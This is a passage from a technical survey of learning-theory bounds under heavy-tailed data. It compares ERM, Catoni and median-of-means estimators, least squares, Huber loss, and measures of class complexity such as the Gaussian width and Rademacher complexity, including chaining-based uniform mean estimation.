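When the loss differences are unbounded, the fact that losses are not negative still helps. A single enormous loss can make an average far too high, but no single loss can make it far too low. The October 2026 paper by Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, turns this into a bound for a whole class. Suppose that $\mathbb Ef(X)^p\le M_p$ for every $f$ in a countable class and some $p$ between 1 and 2, with $p>1$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

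$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)+M_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac p{p-1}\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The dependence on $\delta$ is logarithmic even for losses with infinite variance.

For a single predictor the proof uses the inequality $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^p/p$ for $u\ge0$. It bounds the exponential moments of $-f(X)$, so the usual argument through Markov's inequality works for underestimates of the risk. For the class, the proof bounds the largest underestimate, $\sup_f(R(f)-\hat R(f))$. Setting the losses of the $i$-th observation to zero raises this supremum by at most $f_i(X_i)/n$, where $f_i$ attains the new supremum. Since $f_i$ depends only on the other observations, the $p$-th moment of the rise is at most $M_p/n^p$. Eshima and colleagues extend McDiarmid's inequality, which assumes a fixed limit on each change, to functions with this property. Earlier in 2026 Aminian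 had proved a bound for finite classes.

To apply the inequality to ERM, let $\varepsilon$ be the sum of its two error terms. Then $R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon$, and so

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le\big[\hat R(f^*)-R(f^*)\big]+\varepsilon .$$

The remaining danger is an inflated empirical average at $f^*$, since an inflated average at any other predictor only makes ERM avoid that predictor. Chebyshev's inequality, which gave a weak bound when applied to every function, is now needed only at $f^*$.

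At moderate confidence, this bound is much smaller than the one from applying Chebyshev's inequality to every predictor. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors, their losses have mean and variance at most 1, so that $M_2\le2$, and $n=10{,}000$. Because the class is finite, a union bound can replace the Rademacher term. At a failure probability of 5%, split evenly between the two brackets, $\varepsilon$ is 0.065 and the inflation of $\hat R(f^*)$ is at most 0.063. The excess risk of ERM is then at most 0.13, which is close to the bound of 0.092 for Catoni's estimate, whereas applying Chebyshev's inequality to all 1,000 predictors gives 2.8. At a failure probability of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.09, but the bound on the inflation is 14, while the excess risk bound for Catoni's estimate is 0.13.

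An inflated average loss for $f^*$ leads ERM to a bad choice only if the averages of the other predictors do not rise as well. Suppose $f^*$ has a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, so its risk is 0.001 and its variance is about 1. Its only rival always has a loss of 0.09. With $n=10{,}000$, about one sample in a hundred contains a loss of 1,000. In such a sample the average for $f^*$ is at least 0.1, so ERM picks the rival, with an excess risk of 0.089. With $\alpha$ set for $\delta=1\%$, Catoni's estimate for $f^*$ in the same sample is about 0.02, so minimising it selects $f^*$.

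The ERM bound derived from the 2015 proof is consistent with this failure. Here $D(f,f^*)$ is about 1,000, so the term $\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)/n$ alone is 0.1. Theorem 1 contains the same term for Catoni's estimate, which does not fail in this way in the example.

### Squared loss when only the noise is heavy-tailed

Linear regression with squared loss lies between these cases. The loss difference $(g-g^*)^2-2\xi(g-g^*)$ is unbounded if the noise $\xi$ is, but the quadratic part $(g-g^*)^2$ is never negative, so only the multiplier part $2\xi(g-g^*)$ can make ERM prefer $g$ to $g^*$. *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) bases its analysis of ERM over convex classes on this observation. ERM's choice has an average loss on the sample no higher than that of $g^*$, so ERM cannot choose a predictor whose average quadratic part exceeds its average multiplier part. The analysis therefore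 needs a lower bound on the quadratic part, but no upper bound.

Heavy tails weaken lower bounds far less than two-sided bounds. In Mendelson's example, a variable $U$ satisfies $|U|=2\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n^2$ and $|U|=1$ otherwise, with $n\ge100$. Its second moment is about 1. In roughly one sample out of $n$, a single large value lifts the average of the $U_i^2$ to about 5, so no two-sided bound can hold with exponentially high probability. But the average never falls below 1, so the lower bound always holds here. In general, the small-ball condition ensures that, with probability exponentially close to 1, the quadratic part exceeds a fixed fraction of its expectation for all predictors farther from $g^*$ than the radius $r_q$.

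A second radius accounts for the noise. It is defined like the $r_m$ of the pairwise methods, except that the signed average of the multiplier part must be small with probability at least $1-\delta$ instead of in expectation. Under heavy-tailed noise this radius grows like a power of $1/\delta$. The distance from ERM's choice to $g^*$ is at most a constant times the larger of the two radii.

The approach also improves on the classical theory for bounded data. Suppose the inputs are vectors of $h$ random signs, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most $R$, and the noise is $\pm\sigma$ with $\sigma\le R$. For large samples, the classical theorem bounds the squared error by order $R^2h/n$ even when there is almost no noise, whereas the correct order is $\sigma^2h/n$.

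### The price of high confidence in least squares

In *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, Lecué and Mendelson (2014) bound the error of least squares with $h$ coefficients explicitly in terms of $\delta$. They assume the small-ball condition, noise that is independent of the inputs with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and $n$ at least a constant times $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta-e^{-cn}$, the error is then at most a constant factor times the Chebyshev bound $\sigma^2h/(n\delta)$. The constant factor in the bound and $c$ depend only on the small-ball constants. If the noise depends on the inputs, they obtain a bound of the same form under fourth-moment assumptions on the noise and the predictors.

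The factor $1/\delta$ is provably unavoidable. For standard Gaussian inputs and any $x\ge1$, there is a noise distribution with variance 1 for which the excess risk of least squares is at least $c_2xh/n$ with probability at least $c_1/x$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants. The distance between the estimated and true coefficients therefore grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$.

An approximate calculation explains this result. The error in the coefficients is close to $\frac1n\sum_i\xi_iZ_i$. For Gaussian inputs, the squared length of this vector is about

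$$\frac hn\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i^2 .$$

The excess risk is thus $h/n$ times the average squared noise, which can be heavy-tailed if we assume only that the noise has finite variance. Let the noise follow Catoni's three-point distribution with extreme values $\pm1000$, as in the example with constant predictions, and let $n=10{,}000$ and $h=10$. In the one sample in a hundred that contains an extreme value, the average squared noise is 100 and the excess risk is about 0.1. Up to constants, the pairwise methods guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.0015 at the same confidence.

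By the same formula, the problem fades quickly when the noise has more moments. If $\mathbb E\xi^4=10\sigma^4$, Chebyshev's inequality keeps the average squared noise below $1.32\,\sigma^2$ with probability 99% at this sample size. The excess risk of least squares is then at most about a third larger than it would be with Gaussian noise of the same variance. The average squared noise, and with it the bound, becomes several times larger only at failure probabilities near $1/n$.

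### Heavy-tailed inputs

Large inputs, unlike large noise, can make regression more accurate. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) studied linear regression with thin-tailed noise and true coefficients. Each input coordinate independently follows a symmetric stable distribution with tail index $a<2$, and so has infinite variance. They analysed ERM with a convex penalty on the coefficients as the sample size $n$ and dimension $h$ grow at a fixed ratio $n/h$, and their results cover squared, absolute and Huber losses. They derived the limits with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations with 128 coefficients agreed closely.

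| As $n/h$ grows | Gaussian inputs | Stable inputs, index $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction error | $(n/h)^{-1/2}$ | $(n/h)^{-1/a}$ |
| Probability that the error exceeds a fixed size | exponentially small | $(n/h)^{-1}$ |

With $a=1.5$, a hundred times more data divides the median error by about 22, compared with 10 for Gaussian inputs. An observation with one huge coordinate determines the corresponding coefficient almost exactly. But a new input may be huge in a different coordinate, which magnifies any remaining error in that coordinate's coefficient, so the probability of a large error falls only in proportion to $h/n$. The prediction error follows a stable distribution, so its mean square is infinite at every sample size, and bounds on the excess risk under squared loss cannot describe this problem.

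These large errors are not due to a flaw in ERM. If the coefficients and the noise are Gaussian, the best possible predictor given the data is least squares with a quadratic penalty, one of the methods that Takanami and colleagues cover, and its errors follow the same law.

Rare inputs can make least squares fail even when nothing is heavy-tailed. Lecué and Mendelson construct problems in which the response and every feature lie between $-1$ and $1$, yet, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some least-squares solution has arbitrarily large excess risk. An insurer would meet this problem if a feature marked a type of policy so rare that the sample probably contained no example of it. Without an example, every value of that feature's coefficient fits the data equally well, so a robust estimate of the risk cannot help, but a limit on the size of the coefficients can.

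### Changing the loss

If responses may be heavy-tailed, one can keep ERM and replace the squared loss with one whose slope is bounded. Huber's loss with threshold $\tau$ is quadratic for residuals up to $\tau$ and has slope $\tau$ beyond. The losses of two predictors then differ by at most $\tau$ times the difference between their predictions, so the bounded-difference bound holds with no condition on the response. Zhang and Zhou point out that the hinge and logistic losses used in classification also have bounded slopes. With convex losses and linear predictors, ERM is a convex problem, unlike minimising a median of means.

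But the new loss may have a different best predictor. The best predictor under absolute loss is the median, which differs from the mean for skewed data like insurance claims. Suppose claims follow a Pareto distribution with smallest value 1 and tail index 3, and the insurer predicts a constant. The mean is 1.5. The best constant under Huber's loss with threshold $\tau\ge1$ is the $c$ that solves $1.5-c=\frac1{2(c+\tau)^2}$.

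| Loss | Best constant | Excess risk under squared loss | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.260 | 0.058 | 1 |
| Huber, $\tau=1$ | 1.414 | 0.0074 | 1 |
| Huber, $\tau=5$ | 1.488 | 0.00014 | 5 |
| Huber, $\tau=10$ | 1.496 | 0.000014 | 10 |
| Squared | 1.500 | 0 | unbounded |

More data does not reduce the excess risk in the third column. An insurer that used absolute loss would undercharge by 16% on average, however large the sample. Raising the Huber threshold $\tau$ removes most of this bias, but the bound on the excess Huber risk grows in proportion to $\tau$. For constant predictors in an interval of length 1, the bound is $3.45\,\tau/\sqrt n$ at a failure probability of 5%. If the noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs, and the class contains the true regression function, all these losses have the same best predictor, so changing the loss introduces no bias.

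## How the size of the function class enters the bound

The error bound for each approach so far includes a term for the size of the function class, but the approaches measure that size differently. Some measures depend only on the variances and correlations of the losses, while others also grow when a single observation is extreme. Under heavy tails, the two kinds can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

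### The Gaussian width

For light-tailed losses the natural measure comes from Gaussian variables. Take jointly Gaussian variables $G_f$, one for each function in the class, with mean zero and the same second moments as the functions, so that $\mathbb E\,G_fG_{f'}=\mathbb E f(X)f'(X)$. The Gaussian width of the class is

$$w(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}G_f .$$

For a fixed finite class with Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n$, the central limit theorem implies that $\sqrt n\,\mathcal R_n$ converges to $w(\mathcal F)$ as $n$ grows. At a given sample size, $\sqrt n\,\mathcal R_n$ can be much larger than $w(\mathcal F)$.

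Talagrand proved that the Gaussian width $w(\mathcal F)$ and the chaining functional $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)$ agree up to universal constants, where $d$ is the mean-square distance. The main term in Theorem 1 of Brownlees and colleagues, $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)/\sqrt n$, is therefore of the same order as $w(\mathcal F)/\sqrt n$. Heavy tails affect the theorem's class term through $\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)/n$, where $D$ is the supremum distance.

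### One extreme value among a million coordinates

Let $X$ have $h$ independent coordinates. Each takes the values $\sqrt{nh}$ and $-\sqrt{nh}$ with probability $1/(2nh)$ each and is 0 otherwise, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The class consists of the $h$ coordinates and their negatives. As in Catoni's three-point example, the distribution changes with $n$.

A sample contains $nh$ coordinate values, of which one on average is non-zero. With probability $1-1/e\approx0.63$ there is at least one, and it moves the average of its coordinate to $\pm\sqrt{nh}/n=\pm\sqrt{h/n}$. Random signs do not change this, so

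$$\mathcal R_n\approx0.63\sqrt{\frac hn}.$$

A median of means for each coordinate has a much smaller error. With $K=\lceil8\log(h/\delta)\rceil$ blocks, the union bound gives an error of at most about $\sqrt{32\log(h/\delta)/n}$ in all coordinates at once.

For $h=1{,}000{,}000$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n$ is 2.0 and the union bound is 0.08. The uniform median-of-means bound contains the term $64\,\mathcal R_n$, which is 128. The estimator still performs well, because one extreme value spoils only one of its 148 blocks. The table gives the size of each class term in this example. The entry for the number of functions is a complete error bound, while the others omit constants and confidence factors.

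| Measure of size | Term in the bound | Finite when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions $N$ | $\sqrt{v\log(N/\delta)/n}$ | the class is finite and so is the variance | 0.08 |
| $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)$ and $\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)$, Theorem 1 of 2015 | $\gamma_2/\sqrt n+\gamma_1/n$ | both functionals are finite, so losses differ by bounded amounts | about 200 |
| $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d_X)$, Theorem 2 of 2015 | $\Gamma_\delta/\sqrt n$ | the functional is finite on almost every sample | more than 6 |
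| Rademacher complexity | $\mathcal R_n$ | $\sup_f\lvert f(X)\rvert$ has a finite mean | 2.0 |
| Gaussian width | $w(\mathcal F)/\sqrt n$ | $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)$ is finite | 0.016 |

If the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n$ lies between $\frac1n\mathbb E\sup_f|f(X)|$ and $\mathbb E\sup_f|f(X)|$, so it is finite exactly when $\mathbb E\sup_f|f(X)|$ is finite.

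The figure of 200 comes almost entirely from $\gamma_1$. Two coordinates can differ by $2\sqrt{nh}\approx632{,}000$. Partitions into $2^{2^j}$ cells cannot separate two million functions before stage $j=5$, so $\gamma_1$ is $1+2+4+8+16=31$ times that distance. The empirical distance $d_X$ is less sensitive, but an extreme value in the sample still puts its coordinate at a distance of $2\sqrt h=2{,}000$ from the coordinate's negative.

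### Why bounds for robust methods contain the error of the plain average

By symmetrisation, the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n$ equals the expected uniform deviation of the plain averages up to constant factors, provided the functions have mean zero. A bound for a robust estimator that contains $\mathcal R_n$ therefore contains the expected error of the plain average, the method that the estimator is meant to replace. In the example, the plain averages err by 3.2 in most samples.

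This is clearest in the uniform bound that Oliveira and Resende proved for trimmed means. Its class term is the expected uniform deviation of the plain average, multiplied by 3,072 when the data are clean. In the median-of-means proof, the class term arises when the contraction principle replaces the smoothed, bounded count of bad blocks with the untruncated block averages.

The median-of-means bound improves only the dependence on the confidence level. By Markov's inequality, the uniform deviation of the plain averages over a symmetric class is at most $2\mathcal R_n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta\ge1/32$, this is no larger than the term $64\,\mathcal R_n$ in the median-of-means bound.

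The union bound avoids the problem in the example, but for infinite classes, even the bound that uses a finite net still contains a Rademacher term.

### Which term is unavoidable

Lower bounds exist for linear functions, where uniform estimation amounts to estimating a mean vector. For a symmetric set $S$ of vectors, define the norm $\|x\|_S=\sup_{t\in S}\langle t,x\rangle$. If an estimate of $\mathbb EX$ has error $r$ in this norm, its inner product with each $t\in S$ estimates $\mathbb E\langle t,X\rangle$ with error at most $r$. The example above corresponds to the maximum norm.

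Lugosi and Mendelson (2018), in *Near-optimal mean estimators with respect to general norms*, constructed an estimator for any norm that requires only a finite covariance matrix. Its error is at most of order

$$\mathcal R_n+\frac{w(S)}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{v\log(2/\delta)}n},$$

where $w(S)$ is the width of the functions $\langle t,\cdot\rangle$, $v$ is their largest variance and $\mathcal R_n$ refers to the centred data. Two observations about the plain average led them to this form. At constant confidence its error is of order $\mathcal R_n$ for every distribution, and for sub-Gaussian data at high confidence the other two terms describe it.

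In *Optimal robust mean and location estimation via convex programs*, Depersin and Lecué (2021) removed the Gaussian width from this upper bound and kept the Rademacher complexity. They also proved that for Gaussian data no estimator has an error below a constant times $w(S)/\sqrt n+\sqrt{v\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

A Bayesian argument explains the width in the lower bound. Suppose the data are Gaussian with known covariance $\Sigma$, and the unknown mean has a very spread-out Gaussian prior. Given the sample, the mean is then almost exactly Gaussian, centred at the sample average with covariance $\Sigma/n$. By Anderson's inequality, a ball of given radius in the norm captures the most probability when it is also centred there. No estimate is therefore better than the sample average, whose error is the norm of a centred Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma/n$ and has expectation $w(S)/\sqrt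 n$.

Earlier lower bounds, which used covering numbers, can be too small. If the coordinates of $X$ have variances $1,\frac12,\frac13,\dots,\frac1h$ and we measure error in the Euclidean norm, the covering-number bound does not grow with $h$, but the width and the true difficulty of the problem both grow like $\sqrt{\log h}$.

The bounds still differ because the lower one contains the Gaussian width and the upper one the Rademacher complexity. In the Euclidean norm, finite variance is enough to close this gap, because the random signs cancel the cross terms in expectation and leave $\mathcal R_n\le\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$. In the maximum norm, Depersin and Lecué close it if $n$ is at least of order $\log h$ and the coordinates have moments of Gaussian size up to order $\log h$. The example violates the moment condition, and its two terms differ by a factor of about 125. Oliveira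 and Resende remarked in 2023 that their class term had been shown to be necessary only for Gaussian vectors.

### Estimating the links of a chain

Previous methods compute one robust estimate for each function, and the proof must then show that similar functions have similar errors. Bartl and Mendelson (2026), in *Uniform Mean Estimation via Generic Chaining*, instead fix a chain of approximations before using the data, robustly estimate the mean of every link, and add up the estimates.

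The method is easiest to follow for the means $R(f)=\mathbb Ef(X)$. Choose finite subsets $\mathcal F_s$ of the class with at most $2^{2^s}$ functions each, and let $\pi_sf$ be the member of $\mathcal F_s$ closest to $f$. Then

$$f=\pi_{s_0}f+\sum_{s=s_0}^{s_1-1}\big(\pi_{s+1}f-\pi_sf\big)+\big(f-\pi_{s_1}f\big).$$

The estimate of $R(f)$ is the sum of a median of means for $\pi_{s_0}f$ and one for each link in the sum, and it omits the last bracket. The median of means at stage $s$ has failure probability $e^{-2^{s+4}}$, so it uses more and shorter blocks as the links become finer.

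There are at most $2^{2^{s+2}}$ different links at stage $s$, so by the union bound all their estimates succeed together with probability at least $1-e^{-2^{s+3}}$. The error for each link is then at most

$$C\,\frac{2^{s/2}}{\sqrt n}\,\big\|\pi_{s+1}f-\pi_sf\big\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square. With well-chosen sets $\mathcal F_s$, adding up these errors gives $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)/\sqrt n$, and hence $w(\mathcal F)/\sqrt n$, up to a constant. The chain starts where $2^{s_0}$ is about $\log(1/\delta)$, and it stops where $2^{s_1}$ is a small multiple of $n$, since there cannot be more blocks than observations. The function $\pi_{s_1}f$ is then so close to $f$ that ignoring the difference adds another error of order $w(\mathcal F)/\sqrt n$. For $\delta\ge e^{-cn}$, with $c$ a small constant, the estimates $\tilde\mu_f$ therefore satisfy

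$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\tilde\mu_f-R(f)|\le C\Big(\frac{w(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt n}+\sigma_{\mathcal F}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}\Big),\qquad\sigma_{\mathcal F}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f\|,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This argument uses only second moments. The paper does not cover this case because it states its theorem for functions with mean zero, whose means would be trivial to estimate. The case shows that when the variance is finite, the Gaussian width can replace the Rademacher complexity. In the example with a million coordinates, the bound is of order 0.02.

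To choose the sets $\mathcal F_s$, the user needs a distance oracle, which is a function $\rho(f,f')$ that agrees with $\|f-f'\|$ up to a constant factor $\kappa$. Estimating all the distances from the data would itself be a uniform estimation problem with heavy-tailed variables.

To select a predictor, we can apply the method to the differences $f-f_0$ for some fixed $f_0$ in the class. Then $\sigma_{\mathcal F}$ becomes the largest distance to $f_0$, and the variance of the individual losses drops out, as it does for ERM and pairwise comparisons. For absolute loss, an oracle for distances between predictors is enough, and the excess risk is then at most of order $w(\mathcal G)/\sqrt n$ plus the confidence term, where $\mathcal G$ is the class of predictors. This bound requires no moment condition on the response and only finite variance for the predictions, whereas the 2015 theorem requires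 bounded predictions.

### The general theorem and its diameter

Bartl and Mendelson solve the harder problem of estimating $\mathbb E\,u(f(X))$ for every $f$, where $u$ is a given function such as $u(t)=t^2$. Their error bound depends on the geometry of $\mathcal F$ and not on that of the transformed class. They assume that:

- the functions in $\mathcal F$ have mean zero, and $-f$ belongs to the class whenever $f$ does;
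- the user has a distance oracle with factor $\kappa$ for the class together with the zero function;
- fourth moments are comparable to second moments, so that $(\mathbb E|f-f'|^4)^{1/4}\le L\,\|f-f'\|$ for all $f,f'$ in the class or equal to zero;
- $u(0)=0$ and $|u(s)-u(t)|\le\lambda(|s|+|t|)\,|s-t|$ for some increasing function $\lambda$.

The quantity that plays the part of a diameter is

$$\Delta_u=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E\,\lambda(2|f(X)|)^4\big)^{1/4},$$

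which they assume to be finite. It measures how steep $u$ is over the values that the functions take. Their theorem states that for every $\delta>e^{-cn}$ there is a procedure whose estimates $\Psi(f)$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\Psi(f)-\mathbb E\,u(f(X))\big|\le C\,\Delta_u\Big(\frac{w(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt n}+\sigma_{\mathcal F}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}\Big),$$

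where $C$ depends only on $\kappa$ and $L$. The proof is the chaining argument above, applied to the links $u(\pi_{s+1}f)-u(\pi_sf)$. The size of such a link is at most a difference of functions times a value of $\lambda$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its standard deviation is at most a product of two fourth-moment norms, and for this reason the theorem needs the third assumption.

For $u(t)=t^2$ we can take $\lambda(t)=t$, and $\Delta_u$ is at most $2L\sigma_{\mathcal F}$. Plain averages have the same accuracy only if the class is sub-Gaussian.

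For higher powers, plain averages fail even on Gaussian data. Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $h=10{,}000$ dimensions, and suppose we estimate $\mathbb E\langle X,t\rangle^4$ for every unit vector $t$ from $n=10{,}000$ observations. The true value is 3. If $t$ points in the direction of the first observation, then $\langle X_1,t\rangle$ is the length of $X_1$, about 100. Its fourth power is about $10^8$, so the average is at least about 10,000. The theorem gives an error of order $\sqrt{h/n}=1$.

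The method also tolerates corrupted data. If an adversary replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the observations, starting the chain at a later stage limits the extra error to order $\Delta_u\sigma_{\mathcal F}\sqrt\eta$.

The practical difficulty is finding nearly optimal sets $\mathcal F_s$. This optimisation problem depends only on the geometry of the class, not on the data, but it is hard in general. Solutions are known for some classes of linear functions, such as those whose coefficients lie in an ellipsoid. For other classes one can use covers at a sequence of scales, which are much easier to construct. Dudley's entropy integral then replaces the Gaussian width in the bound, and for linear functions of $h$ variables it is larger by a factor of at most order $\log h$.

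### Learning without Rademacher complexity

In *Do We Really Need the Rademacher Complexities?*, a companion paper on regression with squared loss, Bartl and Mendelson (2026) conclude that these complexities are not needed if a distance oracle for the predictors is available. The class $\mathcal G$ must be convex and closed, and the fourth moments of the residuals $g(Z)-Y$ and of differences between predictors must be comparable to their second moments. Responses with a tail index of 3, like share returns, do not satisfy the moment condition.

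Let $\mathcal G_r$ be the set of differences $g-g'$ between two predictors with $\|g-g'\|\le r$, and let $\sigma$ be the root mean square residual of the best predictor $g^*$. The critical radii of the pairwise methods now have Gaussian versions:

$$\rho_q(c)=\inf\{r>0:\ w(\mathcal G_r)\le c\,r\sqrt n\},\qquad\rho_m(c)=\inf\{r>0:\ \sigma\,w(\mathcal G_r)\le c\,r^2\sqrt n\}.$$

The theorem applies to every $r$ above a constant multiple of both radii that also satisfies a covering condition. This condition limits the logarithm of the number of predictors at mutual distance $r$ to a small multiple of $n\min\{1,r^2/\sigma^2\}$, and it raises the smallest permitted $r$ by at most a logarithmic factor. The procedure then returns a predictor with excess risk at most $r^2$, with probability at least

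$$1-2\exp\big(-c\,n\min\{1,r^2/\sigma^2\}\big).$$

Regression problems with the same covariances thus have the same error bound, whether their data are Gaussian or have barely more than four moments.

The procedure uses half of the sample to estimate the risk of every predictor to within a factor of about two, which requires only one robust estimate for each cell of a fine partition of the class. It then discards predictors whose risk is far above the smallest and estimates $\sigma$. It uses the other half to estimate the risk difference of every remaining pair by chaining, with separate estimates for the quadratic and multiplier parts. A tournament like that of Lugosi and Mendelson then selects the final predictor.

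For linear regression with $h$ unrestricted coefficients, Rademacher complexity and Gaussian width both give an excess risk of order $\sigma^2h/n$. They differ when the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 1. With the Gaussian radii, a sample size of order $\max\{1,\sigma^2\}\log h$ is then enough for a fixed accuracy, but Bartl and Mendelson construct inputs for which the Rademacher radii require a sample size of at least order $h^{1/4}$.

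In this construction, each feature is $\pm k^{1/4}$ with probability $1/k$ and $\pm1$ otherwise, up to rescaling, with $k$ proportional to $h$. The fourth moment stays bounded, but in a small sample some of the $h$ features still take a large value, which makes the sample averages of those features about $h^{1/4}/n$. A predictor that puts all its weight on such a feature fits the noise too closely unless $n$ is at least of order $h^{1/4}$.

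The gap is modest in realistic dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million features give $\log h\approx14$ and $h^{1/4}\approx32$. If $k$ also grows with $n$, the same calculation gives $h^{1/3}=100$. The construction concerns only the bounds and does not prove that the earlier tournament or the min-max median of means needs that many observations.

Bartl and Mendelson write that their procedure is not intuitive, "nor is it feasible from a computational perspective". For linear regression, the oracle amounts to knowing the covariance matrix of the inputs up to a constant factor. An insurer with many policies and few claims might have this information. It is not known whether the guarantee is possible without an oracle.

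### Lower bounds for learning

The confidence term in the learning theorem is optimal. For the class term, Bartl and Mendelson compare their radii with a lower bound based on local packing numbers. The local packing number is the largest number of predictors within distance $r$ of some $g_0\in\mathcal G$ that are pairwise at least a constant times $r$ apart. If its logarithm exceeds a constant times $n\min\{1,r^2/\sigma^2\}$, then for every learning method there is a response for which it errs by at least $r$ with probability at least $1/4$.

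By Sudakov's inequality, the logarithm of a packing number at distance $r$ is at most a constant times $(w/r)^2$, where $w$ is the width of the set. The lower bound therefore never exceeds the upper bound. The two agree up to a logarithmic factor for many classes but differ greatly for others, and even for purely Gaussian problems it is unclear which is loose. The lower bound may be the loose one, because it considers only responses of the form $g_0(Z)$ or $g_0(Z)$ plus independent Gaussian noise, with $g_0$ in the class, while the upper bound covers many more. For estimating a mean vector, the Gaussian width turned out to be correct and the covering numbers too small. This does not settle the question for regression, because Depersin and Lecué point to several regression problems in which covering numbers are correct.

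For bounded functions, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, proved in October 2026 a result that shows what a settled answer looks like. They measure a class by its fat-shattering dimension at a scale $s$. This is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, for which the class contains a function matching every pattern of "at least $s/2$ above the threshold" and "at least $s/2$ below it". If a class with values in $[-1,1]$ has dimension $D_s$, then

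$$n=O\Big(\frac{D_s+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

observations are enough to bring all plain averages within $s+\varepsilon$ of their means, whatever the distribution. For every scale and every dimension there is also a class for which no smaller order is enough. Earlier results gave either an error of a constant multiple of $s$ or an extra logarithmic factor in the sample size.

The bounds for heavy-tailed losses have no such counterpart. The fat-shattering dimension depends only on the class, whereas the Gaussian width and the Rademacher complexity also depend on the unknown distribution. The bound of Høgsgaard and Paudice is the closest in form, as it is also stated as a required sample size.

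## Uniform bounds when the loss has no variance

The squared loss on share returns has a tail index near 1.5, so its mean is finite but its variance is not. Predictors can still be ranked by their risk. If only a $p$-th moment is finite, with $1<p<2$, no estimator of a single risk converges faster than $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, and no uniform deviation bound can improve on that rate. The excess risk can shrink faster, because the difference between two losses often has more finite moments than either loss. Below, $v_p$ is a bound on $\mathbb E|f(X)-R(f)|^p$ that holds for every $f$ in the class.

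### Where the 2015 proof uses a variance

The proof by Brownlees and colleagues needs the loss to have a finite variance $v$ in two steps. The first bounds the error of Catoni's estimate for the best function $f^*$ by solving a quadratic inequality. The second uses the identity $\mathbb E(f(X)-\mu)^2=v+x^2$, where $x=R(f)-\mu$, to place the expected equation $\bar r_f(\mu)$ between the parabolas $x\pm\frac\alpha2(v+x^2)$.

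The chaining step also uses a variance, but only that of the difference between two truncated losses. Bernstein's inequality bounds the fluctuation of this difference in terms of the mean-square distance $d(f,f')$, which can be finite even if both losses have infinite variance. Theorem 1 requires the supremum distance $D$ to be finite, and $d$ never exceeds $D$, so under the theorem's conditions $d$ is also finite and we need to replace only the quadratics.

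Fang and colleagues do this with a non-decreasing function $\phi$ that satisfies

$$e^{\phi(x)}\le1+x+C_p|x|^p\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-\phi(x)}\le1-x+C_p|x|^p.$$

Such a function exists only if the product of the two right-hand sides never falls below 1. Fang and colleagues show that the smallest constant for which this holds is

$$C_p=\Big(\frac{p-1}p\Big)^{p/2}\Big(\frac{2-p}{p-1}\Big)^{(2-p)/2}.$$

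It equals Catoni's $\frac12$ at $p=2$ and is 0.44 at $p=1.5$, where the earlier construction by Chen and colleagues uses $1/p\approx0.67$.

The $p$-th moment about $\mu$ does not split exactly into two parts as the second moment does, but $|a+b|^p\le2^{p-1}(|a|^p+|b|^p)$ gives

$$x-2^{p-1}C_p\alpha^{p-1}(v_p+|x|^p)\le\bar r_f(\mu)\le x+2^{p-1}C_p\alpha^{p-1}(v_p+|x|^p).$$

The points where these curves cross a given level have no explicit formula, so for the single mean both papers use $|x|^p\le|x|$, which holds for $|x|\le1$, and solve a linear inequality instead. This works only when the estimation error is below 1 in the units of the loss, so an insurer who records claims in pence instead of pounds needs a larger sample before the theorem applies.

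The rest of the 2015 proof, including its chaining step, requires only that $\phi$ have a bounded slope. If $\alpha$ is of order $(\log(1/\delta)/(nv_p))^{1/p}$, the excess risk of the minimiser is then at most the class term in Theorem 1 of 2015, up to a constant factor, plus a term of order

$$v_p^{1/p}\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

The infinite variance affects only this added term, which comes from estimating the risk of $f^*$ and is absent from the bound for ordinary ERM.

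### Chaining with a Hölder condition

Fang and colleagues take another route in the chaining step, on the ground that Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly to data without a variance. They use the slow growth of $\phi$ at large values, which allows a choice of $\phi$ with

$$|\phi(x)-\phi(y)|\le C\,|x-y|^{p/2}.$$

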